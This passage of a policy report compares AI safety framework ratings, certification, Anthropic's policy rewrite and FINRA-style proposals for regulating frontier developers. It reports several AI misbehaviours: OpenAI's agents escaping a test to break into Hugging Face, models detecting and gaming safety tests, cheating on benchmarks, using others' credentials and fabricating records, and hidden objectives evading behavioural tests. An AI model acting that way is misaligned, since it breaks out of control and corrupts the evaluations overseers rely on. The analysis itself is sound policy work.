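The most detailed grading of frameworks comes from SaferAI, a non-profit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. Scores on each criterion range from 0% if the framework ignores it to 100% if the treatment is exemplary. Two researchers gave the initial scores, and two others reviewed them.

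Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Low scores are partly to be expected when a young industry is judged by an older one's standards, but a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. (Stelling and colleagues also give this figure as 51%, because they report two different numbers for risk analysis.) All 12 companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry without any company breaking its framework.

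The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on much more than their frameworks. The newest edition, published in July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, including current harms, governance and readiness for extreme risks. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the area grades.

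Five companies appear in both exercises. The table gives SaferAI's score for each company's framework, then the institute's grades for the framework and for the company overall.

| Company | SaferAI: framework | Institute: framework | Institute: overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

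Of the other four companies in the index, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral got an F. The institute urges all four to publish a full framework. It says the D- that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got for frameworks largely reflects Chinese regulation. Mistral has signed the EU Code, so the AI Office may have Mistral documents that the graders didn't see.

### How far the graders agree

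The two exercises rank the five companies' frameworks in the same order, except that Meta and Google DeepMind swap places. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. A third rater, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each rater counts. They looked only at the commitments in each framework, and Google DeepMind's framework uses a lot of discretionary wording. Other raters also give credit for safety research and model cards.

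Outsiders also cannot measure how much the individual graders disagreed, because the institute keeps their grades confidential. Stelling and colleagues publish their reasons for all 780 scores, which is far more useful to a regulator, but they discussed the scores until few disagreements remained.

The ratings also differ in age. Stelling and colleagues scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the scores in the study now mostly reflect 2025. The institute collected evidence until 3 June 2026.

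Both exercises largely take companies at their word. Under SaferAI's criteria, a framework gets credit for having a threshold even if the threshold is too high, so Larkfield would get credit for promising to withhold only a model that can disable a power grid. The criteria also can't show whether a company keeps its promises. xAI committed in its framework to sharing test results, yet it released Grok 4 without a model card. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey. xAI, which had always answered before, did not, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. It is hard to know how much of that fall was due to the missing answers rather than to worse safety.

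The raters have their own interests. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third in its study. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI. Its indicators include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A campaign group may reasonably consider these things, but a state that tied a legal defence to the overall grade would be rewarding companies for answering the survey and endorsing the statement.

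Small differences in a score would also have large legal effects. OpenAI scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. If a state gave a legal defence only to companies with at least a C+, OpenAI wouldn't get it, although the reviewers probably couldn't judge its safety to within 0.02 points. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition, but the institute has since added indicators on safety incidents and military use, which may partly explain the fall.

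Changes in the questions affect other ratings as well. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores what companies disclose. The average fell from 58 points out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the researchers had changed the criteria and added companies, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). A company with a dangerous model can still score well on this index if it discloses enough about the model.

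An agency that wants to buy a particular model needs evidence about that model. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the institute's scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in use. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched a tracker in December 2026 that rates models on 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers who hid instructions in the material a model was reading succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Argon only 2.3% of the time. But Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated on 62.8% of the tasks in another benchmark, so a single grade for Google would be little help in judging either model.

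### What a certificate adds

Certification to a management system standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, is pass or fail. How much a pass should reassure a regulator depends mainly on how often the certifier passes companies that don't meet the standard.

Suppose 80 of 100 developers manage AI adequately. A certifier passes 95% of those 80, which is 76 companies, and 60% of the other 20, which is 12. Of the 88 certified companies, 76 are adequate, or about 86%. The regulator was already 80% confident that any given developer was adequate before she saw a certificate, so she has learned little. The table compares this certifier with a stricter one that passes only 10% of the inadequate companies.

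| | Lenient certifier | Strict certifier |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate developers that pass | 76 | 76 |
| Inadequate developers that pass | 12 | 2 |
| Chance that a certified developer is adequate | 86% | 97% |
| Chance that a rejected developer is adequate | 33% | 18% |

The lenient certifier's certificates would be hardly more informative if it passed more of the good companies. If it passed all 80 of them and still passed 12 of the others, a certified company would have an 87% chance of being good.

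The result also depends on how many developers are adequate to begin with. If only 40 of the 100 were, a developer certified by the lenient certifier would have about a 51% chance of being adequate, and one certified by the strict certifier about 86%. The regulator would then need a certificate from the strict certifier to be as confident as one from the lenient certifier makes her in the stronger industry.

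A legislature that lets a certificate excuse a developer from a duty therefore needs to know roughly how many bad companies are certified, and certifiers have little reason to publish that figure. A public body could estimate it by paying a second team to re-examine a random sample of certified companies, or by giving certifiers records with known faults. Even the strict certifier's 97% would apply only to how the company manages AI, not to the safety of its next model.

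### Anthropic rewrites its policy

METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and the first developer tried one that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Much of the appeal was that developers promised to stop if a model reached a dangerous level of ability and the safeguards weren't ready. Officials could rely on such a promise without knowing how capable the next model would be.

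In February 2026 Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it no longer promises to do so when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The policy now relies more on published plans for improving safety and on regular risk reports.

Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if a careful developer stops while less careful ones carry on, it loses its influence over the technology and the public may be no safer. The argument has some merit, and a pledge that a company would abandon under pressure is of little use to a regulator. But the new condition is hard for outsiders to check, because they would have to judge which developer is ahead and by how much. If every leading company adopted the condition and the race were close, none of them would be obliged to stop.

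The institute's reviewers want Anthropic to reverse the change. They found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, and complained of a "moving goalpost" that had undermined safety frameworks generally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the companies did this before governments had put a durable alternative in place. Anthropic had dropped one of its most important promises, but its framework still received the highest grade in the index, a B-, partly because the policy is comparatively detailed and commits the company to outside audits.

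A developer may also have more than one framework. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53, but Stelling and colleagues scored its Responsible Scaling Policy because they considered it more comprehensive. A good score may therefore apply to a document other than the one the state can enforce.

Suppose a state gives Larkfield a legal defence in January because Larkfield promises in its framework to hold back models that could help criminals break into hospitals. In March Larkfield deletes the promise. If the statute refers only to "the developer's framework", Larkfield keeps the defence. SB 53 would require it to publish and justify the change, but nobody would have to approve it. A legislature could instead tie the defence to a dated version of the framework, let stricter versions take effect at once, and require a new review for weaker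 ones. Officials would then have to decide which changes weaken the framework, and Google's new cybersecurity threshold shows how hard that can be.

### What the Hugging Face incident showed

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI had a published framework and California's SB 53 had been in force for half a year. Politico found that the incident still fell outside the state's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily.

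California relies on a developer's framework to prevent disasters and on incident reports to learn when prevention has failed. The reports didn't help in this case, because SB 53 counts a loss of control as an incident only if somebody dies or is injured. An official who read OpenAI's framework and saw no incident reports might have concluded that the framework was working.

The ratings weren't designed to catch this either. The institute's index, published the same month, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, with a C+. Its evidence predated the break-in, and its graders can't inspect a company's test environments. Their written advice was more useful than the grade, because they had told OpenAI to evaluate the risks of using models internally before using them widely.

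On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by applying it before a model's release, during training and testing. A year earlier, Lehane had wanted the state to accept membership of other schemes in place of its own rules. Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would have to watch a model for signs of a serious incident and protect against models that get around internal security controls. OpenAI defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could both get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, so a model that deleted a hospital's files without exposing them might not count.

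Nathan Calvin, who has followed OpenAI's dealings with the bill, welcomed the request because many policymakers still don't realise that a model can be dangerous before release. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider suggested, more cynically, that it lets OpenAI advertise how capable its unreleased models are and then take credit for slowing them down. Both could be right. The Next Web adds that OpenAI hadn't said whether it would monitor models in training if the amendments failed, and that California's legislative session was almost over.

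The request was useful because OpenAI knew about the gap from experience. But if a state waits for developers to point out gaps, it will hear mainly about those that have already embarrassed the developers. It could look for others by asking, for each promise in a framework, how officials would find out if the developer broke it.

### Whether behavioural tests can prove safety

Much of the evidence behind frameworks and ratings comes from behavioural tests, in which testers give a model tasks and record what it does. In May 2026 Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argued that governments are asking such tests for more than they can provide. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

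1. Laws and policies increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, won't escape control and can't cause a catastrophe.
2. A behavioural test records only what the model does during the test.
3. A model that hides an objective while testers are watching leaves the same record as one that never had it.
4. A clean record therefore can't show that the objective is absent.

Seth and Sankarapu compared 21 laws, policies and voluntary frameworks with the access outside testers usually get. They judged that testers could partly close the gap for the EU's rules on the most advanced models, but could not do so for SB 53 with the tools now in wide use. They accept that behavioural tests work well for checking narrower claims, such as whether a model is biased or has a particular ability.

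The first step in Seth and Sankarapu's argument, their account of what governments "demand", is the weakest. Although they distinguish what satisfies a law from what an outsider could verify, this account depends a good deal on interpretation, and they checked only four of the 21 documents against the primary legal text. SB 53 requires a developer to describe and publish how it handles catastrophic risk, but not to prove that a model has no hidden objectives. Their argument fits the FRONTIER Act better, because a licensed verifier would have to decide whether catastrophic risk was acceptably low.

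The third step of the argument is sound, but it rules out only certainty, and a regulator can act on less. Suppose 10% of models have a hidden objective, and a test detects 30% of those and never flags a model without one. Passing the test lowers the chance that a model has a hidden objective from 10% to about 7%. Passing ten such tests would lower it to about 0.3% if the results were independent. They wouldn't be independent if a model could recognise every test and behave well each time, so the value of repeated testing depends heavily on how often models recognise tests and how they behave when they do.

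AI models increasingly detect when they are being tested. OpenAI says this ability grows with each generation of its models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

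In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real work with OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and a wrong explanation made it do much worse. The model succeeded in 61.3% of runs in which it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, and in 22.8% of runs in which it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions.

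These results come from OpenAI's own researchers, who used private records and matched tests with real cases only approximately. A small experiment on an Anthropic model suggests the opposite. When peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the model's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The post covers only one deliberately obvious trap, and peralice describes it as very tentative. But if test scores can mislead in either direction, a regulator can't correct for the error just by assuming that models are worse than they look.

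Behavioural tests are much better at finding faults than at ruling them out. OpenAI has given AI agents large amounts of computing power to search its models for bad behaviour, and Infobae reports that the agents caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. One observed failure shows that a model can fail in that way, whether or not it detected that it was being tested. A legislature could therefore let a failed test trigger a duty, such as a delay or stronger safeguards, without letting a passed test excuse the developer from anything.

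Seth and Sankarapu would add evidence from inside the model, such as results from linear probes, which are simple statistical detectors that read a model's internal activity. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. At those rates, if one response in 1,000 were deceptive, fewer than one alarm in ten would be genuine.

Probes also require access that outside testers usually lack, and developers could train models to satisfy them. Seth and Sankarapu think outsiders could reproduce such tests securely on models of up to 70 billion parameters, but not yet on the largest ones. They concede the methods are immature and propose a voluntary trial. They would change their minds if ordinary tests began to routinely catch hidden objectives before release. If the trial failed, they would want governments to ask developers for narrower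 claims that somebody can check.

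## The comparison with stock exchange listing standards

Supporters of private AI standards often point out that American securities law has relied on private rules for decades. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) and Nasdaq are private businesses that write binding rules for the companies they list, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises them. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) names both exchanges among its models for a private regulator of frontier AI.

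### How listing standards work

Listing standards are the conditions an exchange sets for companies whose shares trade on it. Some are financial. The new Texas Stock Exchange, for example, proposed to accept companies with at least $10 million in pre-tax earnings over three years or a market value of at least $200 million, according to World Law Group's *TXSE's Proposed Listing Standards* (2025). Others concern governance, such as how many directors must be independent of management.

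A standard takes effect in roughly these steps:

1. The exchange drafts a rule and files it with the SEC under section 19(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934.
2. The SEC publishes the proposal, takes comments and approves the rule if it is consistent with the Act. If the SEC misses the final deadline, about eight months after publication, the rule counts as approved.
3. A company that wants to list shows the exchange that it meets the standards, and files audited accounts and other disclosures with the SEC.
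4. The exchange keeps checking. A company that falls short usually gets time to recover.
5. If it doesn't recover, the exchange delists it. The company can appeal within the exchange, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

The SEC's review can hold up a rule for a long time. Nasdaq proposed a rule to delist companies whose market value stayed below $5 million for 30 business days. SEC staff approved it in July 2026, but affected parties asked the commissioners to review the approval, and their request automatically suspended the rule. Dunshee, of the law firm Cooley, notes that the commissioners have no deadline to act. No agency has comparable power over a voluntary safety framework.

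Companies can meet a listing standard without becoming any sounder. On Nasdaq, a company whose shares close below $1 for 30 business days in a row normally has 180 days to get the price back up. Many use a reverse stock split, which combines shares into fewer, more valuable ones. If Larkfield's shares traded at 50 cents, it could combine every ten into one worth about $5 and satisfy the rule without changing its business. The exchanges limit how often a company can do this.

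Exchanges also have a reason to be lenient with listed companies, because they earn money from listings and the trading that follows. *Let's NMS with Texas*, an article in a University of Chicago law review, cites evidence that exchanges tend not to enforce their standards rigorously through formal delisting.

### What the law does with a listing

Under federal law, one effect of a stock exchange listing is to exempt the company from some state rules on selling shares. States can require a company to register its shares before selling them to residents, and some let officials turn down an offering they consider unfair. In 1996 Congress amended section 18 of the Securities Act of 1933 to exempt shares listed on the NYSE, the American Stock Exchange or Nasdaq's main market. Shares on another exchange qualified only if the SEC found that exchange's listing standards "substantially similar" to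 those of the three named markets. The SEC named the qualifying exchanges in Rule 146(b), on the condition that their standards stayed similar.

A public agency therefore validated the private standard before it could override state law. But in 2018 Congress dropped the requirement that an exchange's standards be similar to the NYSE's, so that newer exchanges would be treated equally. The exemption from state law now covers shares in the national market system that are listed on any registered national exchange, though the SEC still reviews each exchange's rules. A legislature could similarly loosen the conditions on an AI standard once reliance on it became routine.

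Even so, the exemption removes only one layer of public review, and a federal layer serves a similar purpose. A listed company must still register its shares with the SEC and publish its accounts. States can still pursue fraud, and investors can still sue over misleading statements. The exemption is therefore much closer to California's clause on incident reports, which requires an equivalent federal rule, than to the near-total defence in the 2025 version of SB 813.

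In 1992 the American Stock Exchange opened the Emerging Company Marketplace, which had lower listing standards, for businesses too small for its main market. It closed the marketplace to new companies in 1995, after scandals at some of those it had listed. At the time, exemptions for listed shares came from state law, so a state that distrusted the new marketplace could refuse to exempt its companies. After 1996, Congress and the SEC made that decision instead. A state that excuses AI developers for following a private standard would be wise to keep the power to stop excusing them if the standard is weakened.

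The other legal use of a listing is to impose a duty on the company. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress decided that listed companies must have an independent audit committee, and it told the SEC to make exchanges enforce this by refusing to list companies without one. Under the SEC's Rule 10A-3, the committee's members must be directors who take no fees from the company except for serving on the board, and the committee hires, pays and oversees the outside auditor.

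Lawmakers could borrow this for AI. Illinois lets the developer choose its auditor, so the managers whose work the auditor will examine could make the choice. The state could instead require a committee of independent directors to choose the auditor. The White House accord calls for an independent board committee, but a signatory that never forms one can keep selling its models.

### What a private rule may be about

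Courts have limited what the SEC can do through exchange rules. In 1988, the SEC barred exchanges from listing companies that reduced their existing shareholders' voting rights. A federal appeals court struck down the rule in *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (1990). The court reasoned that the Exchange Act was mainly about disclosure and fair trading, and that the division of voting power among shareholders was a matter for state law. The exchanges later adopted similar voting rules themselves.

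In December 2024 another appeals court, by nine votes to eight, set aside the SEC's approval of a Nasdaq rule on board diversity. The rule required most listed companies to publish data on the diversity of their boards, and to have at least two directors from specified groups or explain why they did not. The court found that the rule had too little to do with the Act's purposes, such as preventing fraud. So the SEC's agreement is not enough on its own to give an exchange's rule legal force.

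A private AI regulator would probably face similar limits. If Congress created one to prevent catastrophes, developers could challenge a rule on political bias or copyright as outside its purpose. They might also challenge a rule meant to stop criminals from hacking into a single hospital, unless the statute covered harm on that scale.

### Why most AI proposals copy FINRA instead

The exchanges are self-regulatory organisations (SROs), private industry bodies that make and enforce binding rules under a government agency's supervision. The best known of the other SROs is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokers. Mark Thomas, then a Harvard law student, proposed an AI version in April 2026. Thomas (2026) explains in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that a company can choose between exchanges with different rules,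 but a broker has to join FINRA.

| | A stock exchange's listing business | FINRA | Thomas's AI regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members or customers | Companies that want to list | More than 3,000 brokerage firms | Perhaps a dozen frontier developers |
| Can they go elsewhere? | Yes | No | No |
| Effect of expulsion | The company lists elsewhere or trades off the exchanges | The firm generally has to leave the business | The developer may have to stop operating |

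Exchanges that compete for companies may lower their standards to attract them. *Let's NMS with Texas* suggests that a new exchange could relax its standards and put pressure on the others to follow. It notes that the NYSE and Nasdaq both recently won approval to relax governance rules that mattered to technology companies. But competition doesn't always lower standards, because an exchange that lists too many bad companies can lose the investors whose trading it depends on. In 2026 Nasdaq made listing harder for companies based in China, which now generally have to raise at least $25 million from public investors in the US, according to Dunshee.

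Developers can choose among California's IVOs, as companies can choose among stock exchanges. Under the FINRA model, Larkfield couldn't look for a more lenient regulator, and a cautious developer wouldn't lose business to a rival that had joined a weaker body.

The model has critics in Congress. The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA* describes a House bill that would transfer FINRA's powers to the SEC. The bill's sponsor objects that FINRA forces investors into a private system of justice. The bill has made little progress. Hundreds of employees left the SEC in 2025, so the agency might struggle to take over the thousands of examinations FINRA carries out each year.

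### The proposals for an AI regulator

Thomas's first article proposes that Congress create a supervising agency and require every large frontier developer to join an SRO. The agency would recognise the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association to which most leading developers already belong, as that SRO. If Larkfield's model scored above the SRO's threshold on a test of biological risk, Larkfield would have to run further tests before releasing it and strengthen the safeguards if the results were poor. If Larkfield released the model anyway, the SRO could suspend and fine the company.

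Google adopted much of this in June and called its version a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO. In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The same week, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped write a third plan. Thomas's follow-up paper, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), covers the details that the other plans leave out.

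| Proposal | Supervisor | First stage | Later stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | Developers declare that they followed their own frameworks, and auditors check each year | Audits against technical standards that the FARO adopts |
| Hassabis | Unnamed federal body | Voluntary review up to 30 days before release | Models must pass before release in the US |
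| Bessent, as reported | SEC | Not public | Not public |
| Thomas, second article | A new agency built around part of CAISI | A voluntary body whose standards CAISI approves | Compulsory membership and binding rules |

Google's first stage only checks compliance, so Larkfield could pass with its power-grid threshold. It could also respond to the auditor's findings before the report was final, and the report would go to the FARO in confidence. Confidentiality would protect sensitive security details, but the hospital, a court or a state official would learn little from the audit. A listed company, by contrast, has to publish its audited accounts.

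Hassabis would have the body test the models themselves for cyber and biological abilities and for signs of deception. It would update its tests about every three months and eventually write secret ones, so that developers couldn't train models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among developers. Most of the board would be independent, and he hoped the body would be running before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

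Leaders of other AI developers favour different kinds of oversight. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a release, while Sam Altman of OpenAI wants an international body similar to the one for atomic energy. Altman nevertheless praised Hassabis's plan.

The least is known about the Bessent plan. Unnamed people told Eastland and Cook (*US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*) that the White House chief of staff was reviewing it, that President Trump had not yet seen it and that it could still change. The SEC has more experience than any other agency in supervising SROs, but Thomas points out that it lacks the technical staff and security clearances to assess cyber or biological threats. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission supervises a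 private body that sets reliability standards for the electricity grid, so Fortune (2026) is wrong to describe the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority over SROs.

It is unclear whether the administration is still considering the plan. In September it chose the voluntary accord, and Baker Botts notes that the administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping legislation, preferring what Trump called "tremendous self-policing". The Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials Trump appointed in October, is due to report around the start of February 2027 and could revive the idea.

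### Federal purchases as a first step

Thomas thinks the government could begin without a new statute. His plan has four steps:

1. The president uses the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, which would protect them from antitrust claims.
2. The developers form an early version of the SRO, and it writes guidelines for testing models.
3. CAISI decides whether to approve the guidelines.
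4. Federal agencies buy only from developers that comply with them.

This would go beyond current purchasing rules, which don't require a frontier safety standard, and would ease antitrust worries about the accord.

The incentive would vary widely between developers. Suppose complying would cost Larkfield $60 million in extra safeguards and delay. If it made $100 million a year in profit from federal sales, it would comply. If it made $20 million, it could give up federal sales for three years before losing more than compliance would have cost. A developer with no federal customers would have no direct reason to comply.

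CAISI would also have to judge the industry's guidelines on a small budget. If it approved weak ones, a developer could advertise that it met a federally approved standard, and agencies might stop asking harder questions of their own.

### Testing the comparison

The argument from securities law to AI can be set out as five premises:

1. The private body has expertise that the government lacks.
2. A public agency reviews the body's rules and can reject them.
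3. Outsiders can observe whether a company complies.
4. Expulsion hurts enough to make companies comply.
5. The standard addresses the harm that the public body is worried about.

If all five hold, a public body has good reason to give the private standard some legal effect.

The premise about expertise holds fairly well, since an SRO could afford good AI engineers, who Thomas estimates cost roughly $1 million a year. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* adds that members' fees would pay for testing without annual votes in Congress. But exchanges use measures that accountants and traders have used for generations, and there is no agreed measure yet of how much help with a cyberattack is too much. Even a well-paid staff would have to develop the standards as it went along.

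Most current arrangements lack public review. An SRO would correct this if its supervisor were competent. The supervisor would have one advantage over the SEC because it could concentrate on a handful of developers, while the SEC has to follow thousands of brokers and many rule changes.

Compliance is much harder to observe in AI. Anyone can look up a share price, and a lawyer can usually find out whether a director takes consulting fees from the company. An auditor can confirm that Larkfield ran a test, but not that the test would have revealed every dangerous ability. Thomas therefore prefers rules about process, such as a minimum period of testing, to rules about outcomes. Such rules would be easier to enforce, but a company could follow them all and still release a dangerous model, much as a listed company can cure a low share price with a reverse split.

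Financial disclosures can also mislead. Enron was listed on the NYSE and had audited accounts, but the exchange suspended its shares only in January 2002, about six weeks after the company filed for bankruptcy. By then investors had lost nearly everything. Delisting a company after it fails may still warn others, but suspending an AI developer after a catastrophe would come far too late to prevent the harm.

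Expulsion is a stronger threat when membership is compulsory. A developer that left the voluntary White House accord would suffer some embarrassment, but one expelled from a compulsory SRO might have to stop releasing frontier models, a far heavier penalty than delisting. That penalty may be too heavy to use, because officials would hesitate to shut out Larkfield if it were one of only a dozen frontier developers and government agencies relied on its models. Thomas expects the SRO to rely mainly on lighter measures, such as extra tests for a borderline model or closer monitoring of a repeat offender.

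The comparison is weakest on the harm each standard addresses. Listing standards mainly protect investors, who choose to buy a company's shares. They can read its accounts first, spread their money across many companies and sell if they lose confidence. They normally lose no more than they invested. The hospital never chose to deal with Larkfield, couldn't inspect its tests and may suffer losses many times larger than anything it paid an AI company.

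Investors also have some influence over an exchange, because it needs them to trade. An AI regulator paid for by developers gets no business from the people a model might harm. Those people's interests can conflict with the interests of investors, who may profit if Larkfield releases its model early. Larkfield could meet every NYSE listing standard while its model helped criminals break into hospitals, since none of those standards covers this danger.

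An AI regulator could have standards that cover outsiders' safety, directors who represent the public, and an agency that insists on that protection. But stock exchanges have never had to protect people who aren't their customers from rare disasters, so their record would then be weaker evidence that the arrangement works.

### Whether developers would control their own regulator

A body that developers pay for and partly govern may end up serving them. Steele (2026) argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* that self-regulatory organizations (SROs) can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. Tech Policy Press observes that Google's plan both recommends rules and helps define which AI problems count. The FARO would deal with national security risks at the frontier, while most chatbot harms would fall under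 existing law or other new rules.

Nasdaq in the 1990s is a cautionary example for governments that rely on private standards. In 1994 researchers found that Nasdaq dealers rarely quoted many large stocks in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide and cost investors money. The association that ran Nasdaq was supposed to police those dealers. The SEC later required it to give the public more seats on its board.

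Thomas replies that developers already influence AI policy through private lobbying, and that an SRO would replace some of this with a public process. He would also give independent governors a majority on the board. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, so even if all the industry governors voted together, they would need two more votes to pass a rule. They may not vote together, since rivals want one another to face scrutiny and any given rule will cost some developers less than others.

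Rivalry helps only where developers' interests differ. If a weak testing rule would save them all money, none has a reason to complain. Thomas's plan would also require a new independent governor to win majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent ones. He wants governors whom the industry respects, but this requirement would let developers veto the people meant to restrain them. A legislature could require the industry's advice instead of its consent.

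His other, stronger safeguard would let the supervisor demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the SRO's response was inadequate. Developers that wanted to keep control of the drafting would have to produce something acceptable. This works only if the supervisor has enough experts to write a credible rule, so the government would still need to build the expertise that the SRO was supposed to supply. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* also treats such design choices as decisive for whether a FINRA-style regulator would work.

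### Public power in private hands

The private nondelegation doctrine, a constitutional rule, bars Congress from giving a private body coercive power over others unless public officials keep the final authority. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down a law that let a private authority write safety rules for horse racing, because the Federal Trade Commission could not change those rules. Congress gave the commission that power within weeks, and another appeals court then upheld the amended law.

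Enforcement raises the same problem. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded early in the litigation that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI regulator that could ban Larkfield's model would be in a similar legal position.

Thomas's answer is to have the supervisor approve every rule before it takes effect. The supervisor could also edit rules and enforce them directly, and developers could appeal to it and then to a court. His first article would have let the SRO impose major suspensions and large fines, but his second leaves them mostly to the supervisor. This oversight probably satisfies the doctrine, but it gives politicians more control. Thomas notes that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so a supervisor might try to use the SRO for political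 ends. He would limit the supervisor's edits to the subjects listed in the statute and require public comment, stated reasons and court review. He would also let only the SRO's board remove its members.

Voluntary standards raise less of a constitutional problem, because developers choose whether to follow one in return for a legal defence. The hospital might argue that it never consented to a private body's standard that defeats its claim, though legislatures have wide power to change the law on injuries. Some state courts have also refused to let a legislature adopt future versions of a private standard in advance, since the private body could then change the law by itself. Statutes that refer to the latest version of a privately written framework would be most open to that objection.

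The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that fixing the constitutional problem may remove the reason for having a self-regulatory organization (SRO). In 1934, Congress created a system that left the exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said that the government would keep a "shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". After the exchanges' performance fell short, Congress expanded the SEC's power over their rules and disciplinary decisions in 1975, and the SEC has gradually taken more control. An AI regulator with power over billion-dollar products could follow the same path, until it had the approvals, appeals and delays of an ordinary agency.

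Thomas can reply that close supervision hasn't made SROs pointless. FINRA's minor rule changes take effect as soon as it publishes them, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Bigger changes often take a few months, which is still much faster than legislation. An SRO also keeps its higher salaries and fee income however closely an agency supervises it. Thomas accepts that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same advantages, but says it never has.

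The think tank would split the work among several private bodies. One for cybersecurity would answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would define which models count as frontier models and set a minimum level of testing for all of them. The private bodies could test and audit models, but an agency would either make any decision to suspend a model or shut a developer out of the market, or promptly review that decision before it took effect.

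The two plans are similar on that last point, since Thomas also wants the government to handle the most serious cases. They differ more on whether one body or several should do the testing. Specialised bodies might develop better tests, and agencies that already know a subject could supervise them more easily. But a general-purpose model can help with both malware and pathogens, so Larkfield might need several approvals for one release. It might also try to have a borderline model assigned to the most lenient body, a risk the Cato Institute acknowledges. And some dangers don't belong to any one field. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a cybersecurity body could have examined the break-in, but someone would also have had to investigate why OpenAI lost control of them.

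## What happened when other regulators relied on private ratings and inspectors

Regulators outside AI have relied on private checkers for decades, and the results have been measured in several fields. US financial regulators let rating agencies decide which bonds were safe. Medicare accepts private inspections of hospitals. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing's employees approve parts of Boeing's aircraft. The Indian state of Gujarat told factories to hire their own pollution auditors. In all four cases the organization being checked paid the checker, but the public bodies differed in how much of the checkers' work they rechecked.

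### Credit ratings

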